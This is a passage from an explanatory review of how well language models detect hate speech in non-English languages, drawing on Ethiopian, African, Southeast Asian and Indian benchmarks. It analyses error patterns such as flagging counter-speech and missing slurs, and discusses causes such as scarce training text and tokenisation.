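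This is the best-controlled of the three projects because the guidelines, source, class balance and prompt were the same throughout. The prompt gave an English definition of hate speech and six labelled examples in the language of the comments, so it was few-shot rather than zero-shot.

The researchers tested ten models from the GPT-4o, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The next table leaves out DeepSeek-7B and a mid-sized Llama because their published rows repeat each other's numbers, probably through a copying error. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of hateful comments the model flagged (its recall). The second is the percentage of harmless comments it flagged, calculated from the published precision and recall. The two numbers are roughly equal when a model is guessing.

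| Model | English | Mixed English | Amharic | Afaan Oromo | Tigrigna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86 / 11 | 15 / 8 | 21 / 21 | 9 / 7 | 32 / 37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97 / 41 | 68 / 51 | 74 / 76 | 66 / 77 | 81 / 83 |
| Llama 3 70B (compressed) | 98 / 21 | 6 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 13 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 / 65 | 93 / 79 | 100 / 97 | 90 / 91 | 96 / 96 |
| Mistral 13B (compressed) | 98 / 23 | 35 / 25 | 7 / 1 | 13 / 18 | 4 / 4 |
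| Qwen 1.8B | 62 / 29 | 42 / 41 | 29 / 30 | 18 / 20 | 42 / 48 |
| Qwen 7B | 91 / 15 | 31 / 22 | 21 / 34 | 14 / 24 | 32 / 59 |
| Qwen 14B | 94 / 13 | 40 / 23 | 56 / 59 | 24 / 34 | 54 / 65 |

In English, every model could tell hateful comments from harmless ones, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 87.8%. In the three Ethiopian languages, its accuracy was between 47% and 51%, and no model in the table did much better than chance.

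GPT-4o missed 91% of the hate speech in Afaan Oromo, while Mistral 7B flagged nearly everything, including 97% of the harmless comments in Amharic. Ibrahim and colleagues rank Mistral 7B best in all three languages because it has the highest F1, up to 67.3%. But on a balanced set, labeling every comment as hate speech gives an F1 of 66.7%. Speakers of these languages would see too little or too much moderation, depending on which model a platform chose.

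The researchers blame part of the problem on compression (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory), which they applied to the larger open models. Compression may explain why those models stopped flagging comments in the Ethiopian languages. It cannot explain all the results, because the models they did not compress also did no better than random guessing.

Some of the figures are hard to believe. Qwen 7B was right on only 36.5% of the Tigrigna comments. Random guessing on 1,000 comments would almost never score below 45%, so the errors must be systematic. The model may have classified harmless mentions of ethnic groups as hate and missed insults that named no group, or the labels may be faulty. The platforms' terms do not allow the researchers to share the comments, so nobody else can check.

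### Fifteen African languages

Another dataset gives reason to doubt that GPT-4o is only guessing in Amharic. In *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), native speakers labeled tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. Tweets counted as hateful if they attacked people for their ethnicity, religion, gender, disability, politics or another such trait. The researchers tested language models with five prompts, all containing definitions, and averaged the results.

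With no examples, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 61.8% in Amharic, 60.0% in Oromo and 45.8% in Tigrinya. Guessing among three labels would give at most about 33%. GPT-4o was therefore well above chance in Amharic and Oromo and somewhat above chance in Tigrinya, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that it performed at chance level in all three.

Tweets and video comments may differ in difficulty, although GPT-4o handled English comments from the same sort of videos. The AfriHate labels are also learnable, since an encoder trained on them reached a macro-F1 of 75.6% in Amharic. Ibrahim and colleagues report no such check, so some of their 40-point gap may come from labels or comments that no detector could get right.

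AfriHate has no English test set, so it cannot measure the gap directly, but it does show how much the models differ. These are macro-F1 scores in percent, averaged over the 15 languages, with each model's weakest and strongest language when given no examples.

| Model | No examples | 20 examples | Weakest language | Strongest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 71.7 | Tigrinya, 45.8 | Yorùbá, 75.2 |
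| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2 | 57.3 | Twi, 25.5 | Swahili, 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.0 | 58.9 | Xhosa, 25.6 | Swahili, 59.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.6 | 56.4 | Somali, 10.9 | Swahili, 37.1 |
| Aya 23 35B | 19.2 | 48.9 | Twi, 10.7 | Swahili, 34.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1 | 42.1 | Nigerian Pidgin, 6.8 | Tigrinya, 25.6 |

The lowest scores are weak evidence of how well a model understands a language. Nigerian Pidgin draws most of its vocabulary from English, yet Mistral scored 6.8% in it, far below chance, and 50.0% after seeing five examples. Five examples cannot teach a model a language, but they can show it how to answer, so the first score was probably low mostly because the replies were in the wrong form.

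GPT-4o's scores are harder to explain away, and they differ by nearly 30 points between Tigrinya and Yorùbá. The ranking of languages is only approximate, because the proportions of hateful, abusive and neutral tweets differ between the datasets. With 20 examples, GPT-4o's F1 on hateful tweets ranged from 38% in Xhosa to 82% in Kinyarwanda. Muhammad and colleagues give an F1 for each class but not precision and recall, so the low score in Xhosa could mean that the model missed most of the hateful tweets or that it labelled tweets that were only abusive as hateful.

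Some evidence suggests that missed hate is a larger problem than false alarms for a model trained on English. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) tested an instruction-tuned model, further trained on English hate speech data, on the translated versions of HateCheck. The model was nearly perfect on harmless sentences in every language but did poorly on slurs, so such a model would miss insults it had never learned. The Ethiopian results show that other models can make the opposite error, since Mistral and the smaller Llama raised many false alarms.

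### English outside America and Britain

Most English test posts come from America and Britain, but the country samples in HateDay show how well detectors work on English from elsewhere. These samples are based on the location in users' profiles, however, and include some tweets in other languages.

Llama's average precision on Nigerian tweets was 2.6%, about the same as in Indonesian and half its score on American tweets. Aya's was only 1.6%. The lower base rate accounts for much of the gap with American tweets. After dividing by the base rate, Llama did about equally well in all four countries, while Aya was still clearly better on American tweets than on Indian, Nigerian or Kenyan ones. A classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9%, more than three times Perspective's score, although it must have helped that its developers used some of the same guidelines as HateDay.

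India is the exception, with the highest scores of any country for both prompted models and for Perspective. Hate was more than three times as common there as in the United States, which raises average precision. Of the hate in India, 41% was religious, mostly against Muslims.

Mixing languages reduces detection far more. In the Ethiopian comments, GPT-4o found 86% of the hate in English-only comments but just 15% when the writer mixed in Amharic, Afaan Oromo or Tigrigna. Its false-alarm rate hardly changed, so almost all of the drop in performance came from missed hate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may mix languages on purpose to evade moderation. Either way, a platform that counts such comments as English would greatly overestimate how well it moderates them.

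Similarity to English does not guarantee a good score either. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 65.9% in Nigerian Pidgin, lower than in Yorùbá and Igbo, two Nigerian languages unrelated to English. By contrast, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B did better in Pidgin than in any of the other languages except Swahili. This would make sense if weaker models rely more on their English ability.

### Do stronger models close the gap?

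*SEAHateCheck* reports a similar pattern for Indonesian. Its functional tests use the same pool of 655 sentence templates for Indonesian and Singlish, the English-based everyday language of Singapore. The table shows F1 scores in percent for some of the twelve models, without fine-tuning.

| Model | Indonesian | Singlish | Singlish minus Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 65.1 | 73.9 | +8.8 |
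| Ministral | 66.5 | 72.2 | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 77.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen | 73.9 | 73.5 | −0.3 |
| Gemini | 84.6 | 79.9 | −4.7 |
| Gemma | 80.4 | 74.5 | −5.9 |
| o3 | 89.0 | 83.1 | −5.9 |

The small Llama model did best in Singlish out of eight languages. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the test, did best in Indonesian, and Singlish came sixth. The gap between o3's best and worst languages was about 9 points, compared with 15 for Llama.

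This doesn't prove that o3 detects hate better in Indonesian than in English. Singlish is not standard English, and its tests include disguised spellings that the Indonesian tests lack. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 translated the Indonesian sentences from English and two native speakers edited them, so they contain little that is specific to Indonesia. But these features are the same for every model, so they cannot explain why the advantage moves from Singlish to Indonesian as the models get stronger. The gap in reading Indonesian has therefore probably narrowed a great deal.

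In the Ethiopian comments, the gap grew with model size. Qwen's accuracy in English rose from 66% in its 1.8-billion-parameter version to 91% in its 14-billion-parameter version, while its accuracy in Amharic stayed just below 50%. A model that guesses in both languages has no gap, but a large one opens if it learns English first, and the gap can shrink only once the model starts to learn the other language. Models appear to have reached that stage in Indonesian, which has plentiful text on the web, but may not have in Tigrinya.

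The newest comparison, *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026), covers Urdu. Small open models gave about 30% of posts a different label in English translation, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 16% to 18%. The three stronger models did not differ significantly from one another, although Sonnet 4.5 came out more than a year after GPT-4o. The study compared the models' labels with each other rather than with human labels, so these percentages measure consistency, not accuracy. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is the newest model in any of these comparisons, so none of them measures the gap for the much more capable models of late 2026.

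## Which kinds of sentence do the models get wrong?

The most consistent error is flagging counter-speech, in which someone quotes or refers to hate to condemn it. In functional tests published in March 2026, even the strongest model flagged at least two thirds of the Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese sentences that condemned hate by quoting it, but it also caught nearly every open threat.

### A template and its harmless twin

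Röttger and colleagues brought functional testing to hate speech detection in 2021 with HateCheck, a set of tests in English. They interviewed NGO workers and reviewed earlier research to decide which abilities to test. They wrote templates with a gap for the name of a group, so that one template produces a test sentence for every group.

One Indonesian template in *SEAHateCheck* quotes a slogan to condemn it. The table shows the template, with "Hindus" filling the blank, next to the slogan alone.

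| Sentence | Meaning | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Orang Hindu itu sampah | Hindus are scum | Hateful |
| Ucapan kayak "orang Hindu itu sampah" menyakitkan banget | Statements like "Hindus are scum" are deeply hurtful | Not hateful |

The second sentence contains every word of the first, so a detector that only checks for hateful words will flag both or neither and get one wrong.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten other languages. *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to four languages of Singapore: Malay, Tamil, Mandarin and Singlish. For most of the new templates, bilingual speakers corrected a translation from ChatGPT or Google Translate. Some English swear words have no Malay equivalent, so the translators found another insult or dropped the template.

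An ordinary test set can leave many of a model's errors undetected. Ng and colleagues trained mBERT, a multilingual encoder, on labelled posts in English, Mandarin and Malay. It correctly labelled 84.5% of held-out English posts from one of its training datasets, but detected only 21% of the hateful sentences in the Singlish tests.

### Building SEAHateCheck

*SEAHateCheck* covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese with 22 tests and 655 templates per language (654 in Thai, where one template had no suitable translation). For Indonesian, the researchers used GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on only 27 human translations, to translate the templates, and two native speakers then replaced overly literal phrases and slurs that did not fit. For the other three languages, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o proposed translations, and two native speakers per language chose one, edited it or wrote their own.

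Filling the gaps produced 8,190 Indonesian sentences and 35,748 across the four languages, according to the paper's tables (its text gives a lower total). About two thirds are hateful.

Three native speakers then checked each of 3,579 Indonesian sentences, labelling it hateful, non-hateful or nonsensical and marking it if it sounded unnatural or needed context. A sentence stayed in the test set only if all three gave it the label intended for its template and nobody marked a problem. The pass rate was 92% in Indonesian and 85% in Tagalog.

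The annotators agreed closely on what was hateful. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.90 in Indonesian. They agreed much less on whether a sentence sounded natural, with an alpha of 0.13. Some of that disagreement was regional. Annotators from Jakarta found the word "dan" (and) too formal for casual speech, but those from Surabaya did not.

Because the sentences are clear by design and the disputed ones are gone, a wrong answer here is usually the model's fault.

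### The overall scores

The researchers tested twelve models with an English prompt that contained no examples. The prompt defined hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, listed the groups and allowed only "Hateful" or "Non-Hateful" as an answer. The model the paper calls "o3" is o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model.

The paper doesn't state which F1 it reports, but it must be macro-F1, judging by SeaLLM's results in Tagalog. If two thirds of the sentences are hateful, a model that always answers "hateful" gets an F1 of 0.80 on the hateful class but a macro-F1 of only 0.40. SeaLLM came close to doing this. It flagged nearly all the hateful sentences and about 85% of the harmless ones, which gives an F1 of roughly 0.85 on the hateful class and a macro-F1 of roughly 0.55. The paper lists 56.9%, which is close to the macro-F1.

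| Model, without fine-tuning | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| SEA-LION, built on Gemma 2 9B | 78.8 | 77.1 | 74.6 | 81.9 |
| SEA-LION, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 72.1 | 58.4 | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.1 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| SeaLLM 7B | 70.3 | 56.9 | 70.5 | 74.3 |
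| Always "hateful" | about 40 | about 40 | about 40 | about 40 |

Vietnamese has the highest average accuracy over the twelve models (77.6) and Tagalog the lowest (66.7), although the paper's introduction lists Vietnamese as a language with lower accuracy. The weaker models lower the Tagalog average. For o3-mini, Gemini and Gemma, Thai was slightly harder than Tagalog.

Regional training made less difference than the choice of base model. SEA-LION's training raised Llama's score by 7 points in Indonesian but lowered it by 1 in Tagalog. The SEA-LION version built on Gemma scored slightly below plain Gemma in all four languages, but beat it in two others, Tamil and Singlish. A platform that wanted a small model for Indonesian would have done better with plain Gemma than with either SEA-LION version.

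### Failures by type

The table shows the percentage of Tagalog sentences of each type that six of the models labelled correctly. "SEA-LION" here is the version built on Llama.

| Type of sentence | Correct label | o3-mini | Gemini | Gemma | SEA-LION | Llama 8B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Hateful | 97 | 95 | 97 | 59 | 77 | 71 |
| Comparison to vermin, disease and the like | Hateful | 98 | 94 | 98 | 69 | 72 | 79 |
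| Slur | Hateful | 75 | 67 | 83 | 25 | 33 | 42 |
| Implicit insult | Hateful | 88 | 84 | 79 | 57 | 59 | 38 |
| Reference back to a group | Hateful | 98 | 87 | 86 | 72 | 87 | 69 |
| Negated praise | Hateful | 98 | 86 | 82 | 51 | 45 | 60 |
| Negated hate | Not hateful | 87 | 85 | 63 | 73 | 33 | 99 |
| Neutral mention of a group | Not hateful | 90 | 96 | 94 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 14 | 19 | 39 | 41 | 15 | 55 |
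| Counter-speech that refers to hate | Not hateful | 29 | 40 | 39 | 55 | 26 | 86 |

Counter-speech is by far the worst category for the stronger models. O3-mini correctly labelled as non-hateful 14% of the sentences that quoted hate in Tagalog, 32% in Thai and 15% in Vietnamese. It did better on sentences that only described the hate, such as "Saying that you hate [group] shows how misguided you are", getting 29%, 57% and 45% right in the same three languages. *SEAHateCheck* reports the same weakness in Indonesian. In Malay, which is close to Indonesian, o3-mini got 17% of the quoting sentences right and Gemini got 3%.

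A shortage of training text in these languages can't be the main reason, because the models were no better in Singlish, which is based on English. There, o3-mini correctly classified 12% of the sentences that quoted hate, Gemma 2% and Gemini 1%. According to *SEAHateCheck*, *Evaluating ChatGPT against Functionality Tests for Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Pandey and Mukherjee), which covers 11 languages, found that ChatGPT also had trouble with counter-speech.

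The exact percentages are less certain than the number of sentences suggests. The 222 Tagalog sentences that the annotators checked for this test were all made by inserting different groups into ten templates. A model that misclassifies a template for one group will probably do so for most groups, so two templates could account for the difference between 14% and 32%. The failure is not in doubt, because it recurs across templates, models and languages.

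Negation is difficult mainly for the smaller models. A sentence can be hateful because it negates praise, as in "[group] are not worthy of living like other humans", or harmless because it negates something terrible, as in "Let's not stand by while [group] are getting murdered". Llama 8B wrongly flagged two thirds of the harmless negated sentences in Tagalog and about four in ten in Vietnamese. O3-mini classified 87% of them correctly in Tagalog and at least 99% in Thai and Vietnamese.

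An implicit insult demeans a group without describing it in abusive terms. The English original of one template is "If I woke up as a [group], I would kill myself". O3-mini caught 85% to 91% of implicit insults in the three languages, a somewhat lower rate than for open insults. DeepSeek missed more than half of them in Tagalog and Thai.

Some sentences insult an idea or a person and name the group only afterwards, or name the group and then attack it as "you" or "they". For example, one Indonesian template calls an idea "bullshit" and adds that this is no surprise, since it came from a member of the group. The paper's text describes these references across clauses as a weak point, but its tables hardly support this outside Indonesian. In Tagalog, Gemma caught 86% of such sentences and 91% of open insults, while Llama 8B caught a larger share of such sentences than of open insults.

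### Slurs and slang

The paper's tables show that models miss many sentences with slurs, although its text groups slurs with the explicit hate that models detect almost perfectly. In Thai, o3-mini caught 82% of the sentences with slurs, Gemma 55% and DeepSeek 15%. The Tagalog and Vietnamese figures are too uncertain to rank the models, because the fractions imply that only about 12 such sentences in Tagalog and 9 in Vietnamese passed the quality check. O3-mini's 33% in Vietnamese is probably three sentences out of nine.

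The models get sentences wrong when only a slur makes them hateful. A typical example is "the [slur] are at it again", which would be harmless with the name of a football team in place of the slur. A model that does not know the slur has no other evidence that the sentence is hateful. Threats are easier to detect because the verb is an ordinary word that appears throughout the training text.

The model in *From Specialization to Generalization* had the same weakness with slurs, as did mBERT in the tests by Ng and colleagues. mBERT caught 56% of the sentences with slurs in Malay, 40% in Mandarin, 13% in Tamil and none in Singlish, though each figure is based on ten sentences or fewer.

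None of the paper's 22 tests is specifically about slang, although slang-based tests are the hardest according to its abstract. To get more colloquial sentences, the researchers had a SEA-LION model write 19,802 new ones, with instructions to use words such as "bajingan" (bastard) in Indonesian. O3-mini's macro-F1 in Indonesian was 81.5% on the new sentences and 89.0% on the translated templates.

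This drop is poor evidence that slang confuses the model. When native speakers checked 100 of the generated Indonesian sentences, their labels matched the intended ones only 83% of the time, so even a perfect detector would be marked wrong on many of them. They also judged that fewer than half of the sentences tested what they were meant to test.

### Do the models just match words?

A detector could get most of these sentences right by flagging any text in which a group's name appears near hateful or violent words. It would catch open threats and pass neutral mentions, but it would wrongly flag counter-speech and negated hate, and it would miss slurs it had never learned and insults made of ordinary words. Llama 8B behaved much like this. In Tagalog it flagged 85% of the counter-speech that quoted hate but only 72% of the sentences that compared a group to vermin or disease.

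The shortcut also explains why a high score on counter-speech can be weak evidence that a model distinguishes it from hate. DeepSeek has the best counter-speech scores in the Tagalog table, but it flagged fewer sentences of every kind, including real hate. Ng and colleagues found an extreme case in an early SEA-LION model they had fine-tuned. It correctly left 98% of the Singlish counter-speech that quoted hate unflagged, but it caught only 2% of the hateful sentences. A fair test checks whether a model flags hate much more often than it flags people condemning that hate.

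Word matching is a less convincing explanation for o3-mini, because it handled negation well and must therefore have used more than isolated words. It may have detected that the writer was condemning the slogan and flagged the sentence anyway because it contained the slogan. The prompt defined hate speech but did not mention quotation. Adding a line to the prompt saying that condemning hate is not hateful would help to separate the two explanations, but *SEAHateCheck* did not test this.

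The newest models seem to have largely overcome the problem in English. In 2026, Paschalides and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.976 for GPT-6 Sol on HateCheck, which the model could not have reached if it flagged most counter-speech. However, it may have seen HateCheck in training. No comparable result exists for the four languages of *SEAHateCheck*, where the newest models tested date from January 2025.

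### Fine-tuning had mixed effects

The researchers also fine-tuned the nine open models on at most 5,000 labelled posts from each dataset. In Indonesian, six of the nine got worse, including Ministral, which fell from 66.5 to 56.5, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which fell from 67.4 to 57.9. The other three improved. Llama 8B rose from 65.1 to 71.2, the Llama-based SEA-LION from 72.1 to 76.2 and Gemma from 80.4 to 81.7.

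The Indonesian training posts came from Ibrohim and Budi's tweets. Most of the "hate speech" in that dataset consists of ordinary insults, but the researchers apparently counted those as harmless, so the mismatch is probably not the cause. Their training pool had 10,535 tweets, four fifths of the dataset, and 1,457 of these were labelled hateful, four fifths of the 1,821 tweets that attack a protected group.

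*SEAHateCheck* instead attributes this to the imbalance between hateful and harmless posts. The next table compares the balance of the training sample with the average change in macro-F1 across the nine models.

| Language | Hateful share of training sample | Models that improved | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 29% | 3 of 9 | −1.8 |
| Malay | 39% | 6 of 9 | +0.7 |
| Thai | 42% | 7 of 9 | +2.6 |
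| Tagalog | 50% | 8 of 9 | +7.5 |
| Vietnamese | 50% | 9 of 9 | +5.8 |
| Mandarin | 50% | 2 of 9 | −5.4 |

The first five languages fit this explanation well, but Mandarin does not. Its sample was perfectly balanced, yet the models' performance fell more there than in Indonesian. The Mandarin tests include disguised spellings that may be rare in the training posts. In Indonesian, the fine-tuned models got worse at classifying implicit insults and negated praise, which could mean that training on mostly harmless tweets made them less likely to flag anything subtle.

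Fine-tuning often made the models worse at recognizing counter-speech, even when it raised their overall score. In Tagalog, the macro-F1 of the Llama-based SEA-LION rose from 58.4 to 74.0 because it caught far more hate, but the share of hate-quoting counter-speech that it correctly labelled as non-hateful fell from 41% to 7%. In Vietnamese, all nine models improved overall, but six correctly labelled less of this counter-speech after fine-tuning. The paper's text lists Vietnamese among the languages with gains on counter-speech, but its tables show gains for only a few models. Ordinary training posts probably contain too little counter-speech for models to learn to distinguish it from hate, so a higher macro-F1 can come with more wrongful removals of posts that oppose hate.

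### What short, translated sentences leave out

Each test is at most two sentences long, with no surrounding thread, so the tests cannot measure whether a model uses context. The researchers consider detecting hate in such short texts "a trivial matter" for recent models. That is fair for open threats but too generous given the counter-speech results. Ghorbanpour and colleagues found that success on functional tests did not carry over to real posts, which is another reason not to read 89.0 as o3-mini's accuracy on Indonesian social media.

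The tests also leave out insults that only make sense in Indonesia, because each template began as an English sentence. *SEA-SafeguardBench* criticises machine-translated safety tests for the same reason and uses tests written by native speakers instead. The Indonesian annotators noticed that unnatural-sounding sentences were often long, word-by-word translations, and that some insults did not translate at all.

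Swapping different groups into a fixed sentence causes other problems. A Vietnamese template about refusing to date members of a group made no sense when the group was children. Ng and colleagues point out that templates cannot express forms of hate specific to one group, such as some ways of demeaning transgender people.

The paper's table of protected categories leaves out disability for Indonesia, although its text and its Indonesian prompt include it. The Indonesian scores may therefore be a poor measure of how well the models detect abuse of disabled people.

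Finally, the translators preferred sentences in a single language, and the researchers left code-mixing for future work. The tests therefore do not show whether a model that detects a threat in plain Indonesian would still detect it if half the words were in Javanese.

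## Why do models trained mostly on English do worse in other languages?

Scarce training text is the best-supported cause. With less text, a model learns less of the language and less about the society that uses it. How software splits words, unfamiliar slang, mixed languages and safety training in English are other plausible causes, but researchers have rarely tested any of them separately on hate speech.

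### Little training text

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text, so it becomes best at the words and phrases that occur often. Few developers publish each language's share of that text, but Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023. English made up 89.70% and Indonesian 0.03%, according to figures reproduced in *MEXA* (2024). Swedish, with about ten million speakers, had five times the share of Indonesian. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) shows that the training text for Google's PaLM was less skewed toward English, with 77.98% English and 0.159% Indonesian, excluding code.

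Indonesian made up a tiny share of PaLM's training text but still came to 1.175 billion tokens, roughly as much as ten thousand novels. That is plenty for learning common words, but not necessarily rare ones. A slur that turns up once in ten million tokens would appear about 120 times in PaLM's Indonesian text, while an equally rare English slur would appear about 58,000 times.

These two models are old, and developers of newer models mostly don't publish such figures. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated them by having open models write 100,000 texts each from an empty prompt and counting the languages. For Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages matched the published one fairly well (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model). By this estimate, English still makes up a far larger share of the training data of widely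 used open models than of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that is about 40% English.

The examples that teach a model to follow instructions are similarly imbalanced. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open Swiss model, lists 4.18 million of them. The category for African languages has 7,339, while Romansh, a Swiss language with some tens of thousands of speakers, has 46,170. Other categories may include more African text, but the contrast shows how much a language's coverage depends on who builds the model.

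School maths problems are a fairly clean test of how language affects a model's comprehension, because they need hardly any knowledge of a society. Takase and Honda report that Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, solved 78.8% of a set of problems in English and 54.8% of the same set in Swahili. Gemma 3, a stronger model with 27 billion parameters, had about half that gap, solving 96.0% in English and 84.4% in Swahili.

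A language's share of the training text cannot fully explain how well a model does in it. GPT-3.5 clearly outscored SeaLLM on IndoToxic2024, although Wijanarko and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as trained mainly on English and SeaLLM as trained primarily on Southeast Asian languages. GPT-3.5 was probably much larger and better at following instructions. Languages with little text also tend to lack safety training, labelled data and developers' attention, so a correlation between the amount of text and scores does not show which of these shortages lowers the scores. SEA-LION's extra training on Southeast Asian languages comes closest to an experiment, and it raised Llama's Indonesian score on *SEAHateCheck* but slightly lowered Gemma's.

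### How words are cut into pieces

Before a model processes a post, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces called tokens. Developers usually build a tokeniser by starting with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, merges them into a new piece, and repeats this many thousands of times. If the sample is mostly English, common English words soon become single tokens, while words in other languages stay split into several.

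The effect is largest in scripts that the sample hardly contains. The dehumanising sentence "They are not people" has four common English words and typically takes four pieces. In Amharic it is "እነሱ ሰዎች አይደሉም", which has three words and 11 letters. The standard encoding uses three bytes for each letter, so with the two spaces the sentence takes 35 bytes. A tokeniser with no merges joining Amharic letters needs at least 11 pieces for it, and one with no merges for the script at all needs 35.

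The model must then work out meaning from these fragments, where in English it would have whole words. The prompt also becomes longer and more expensive, which matters if it includes examples. The problem is smaller in Indonesian because it uses the Latin alphabet, with one byte per letter, but tokenisers still split unusual spellings. A tokeniser might cut "eljibiti", a phonetic spelling of "LGBT", into "el", "jib" and "iti", none of which is related to LGBT people.

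Developers can add tokens for other languages to a tokeniser's vocabulary. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), which infers a tokeniser's training data from the order of its merges, found that Llama 3's tokeniser reuses the 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's and adds 27,744. Nearly half of the text used to learn the added merges was not in English. On a smaller scale, IndoBERTweet's developers added vocabulary from Indonesian tweets to an existing Indonesian encoder.

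It is hard to say how much tokenisation contributes to errors in hate speech detection, because a language that is rare in the tokeniser's sample is usually rare in the training text too. The Ethiopian results suggest that the script, at least, is not decisive. Afaan Oromo uses the Latin alphabet, yet GPT-4o did no better in it than in Amharic on either the video comments that Ibrahim and colleagues collected or the tweets in *AfriHate*. Tigrinya uses the same script as Amharic, but its score in *AfriHate* was 16 points lower. The datasets differ, so this is only a rough check.

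### Coded names and swear words

People who write hateful posts often avoid a group's ordinary name. Wijanarko and colleagues list "cindo", "chindo" and "cokin" among the words common in hate speech against Chinese Indonesians, and "eljibiti" and "lghdtv+" in hate speech against LGBTQ+ people. "Cokin" comes from an old Jakarta slang that inserts "ok" into words, here into "Cina". "Eljibiti" spells the English letters "LGBT" as Indonesians pronounce them. A model that has not learnt these names may detect an insult but miss that it targets a protected group, and label the post rude rather than hateful.

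Some names for groups are not insults in themselves, so a detector needs information about how different people use a name as well as whom it refers to. For example, many young Chinese Indonesians call themselves "chindo", and a detector that treated the word as a slur would flag their posts.

Swear words can cause the opposite error. Nozza (2021), cited in Röttger, Nozza and colleagues' *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022), found that zero-shot cross-lingual transfer cannot account for taboo expressions specific to a language. Classifiers treated interjections as signs of hate when speakers were using them only for emphasis. A similar Indonesian word is "anjing" (dog), which is a serious insult when aimed at a person but can also be an exclamation about traffic. A classifier trained on English posts has no examples from which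 to learn the difference.

That evidence concerns transfer, and a large language model's training text may well have included both uses of "anjing". The best evidence on prompting comes from *SEAHateCheck*, where models often missed sentences that were hateful only because of a slur. But no study covered here compares a model's recall on Indonesian posts that use coded names with its recall on similar posts that use ordinary names. Some of the words are also new. A model whose training text ended in 2021 could not have learnt a nickname coined in 2023, in Indonesian or in English.

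### Mixed languages and informal spelling

Text that mixes languages contains fewer word sequences familiar to a model, and informal spelling makes this worse. Indonesians spell the word for "not" in many ways, such as "nggak", "gak", "ga" and "gk", and a model that misses it may misinterpret a sentence as meaning its opposite. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that machine translation is especially likely to distort dialect, mixed languages and complex word forms. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* attributes its weaker results in Urdu to both code-mixing and a shortage of training text, but does not test the two separately.

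A direct test found little sign that models do worse on Indian social media posts than on English ones. *Rethinking Hate Speech Detection on Social Media* (Singh, Bhattacharjee and Chakraborty, 2025) introduced IndoHateMix, a set of 11,725 posts from the Indian platform Koo, many of which mix Hindi and English, and compared it with two English datasets. The scores below are F1 scores, apparently averaged over the two classes.

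| Dataset | Language | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | English | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| ImplicitHate | English | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| IndoHateMix | Hindi mixed with English | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

GPT-4o-mini did as well on the mixed posts as on the English ones, and only Perspective did clearly worse. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in more than language. For example, IndoHateMix's annotators counted mockery of a politician's age and looks as hate speech, which might be easier to detect than the veiled racism in ImplicitHate.

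This still contrasts sharply with the Ethiopian comments, where GPT-4o missed most of the hate once writers mixed English with a local language. The most likely explanation is that a model can handle a mixed sentence if it was trained on enough text in both languages, so mixing itself is not the main obstacle. Hindi has far more text on the web than Amharic or Tigrinya, and Indians have been writing it alongside English in Latin letters for years. If so, results for posts that mix Indonesian with Javanese should fall somewhere in between, but that is a guess.

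### Knowing the language and knowing the society

A model may interpret every word of a post correctly and still miss the insult, because it lacks information about the words' associations in the writer's country. Takase and Honda provide the clearest evidence that language ability and knowledge of a country are separate. They tested models on maths problems in Japanese, which mainly require the language, and on quizzes about Japan, which also require knowledge of the country. The table gives some of the models' scores in percent.

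| Model | Maths in Japanese | NIILC quiz | JAQKET quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 30.7 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra Japanese training (Swallow) | 60.0 | 58.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.0 | 26.8 | 49.9 |
| Sarashina2.2 3B, trained on much Japanese text | 60.4 | 52.0 | 68.2 |

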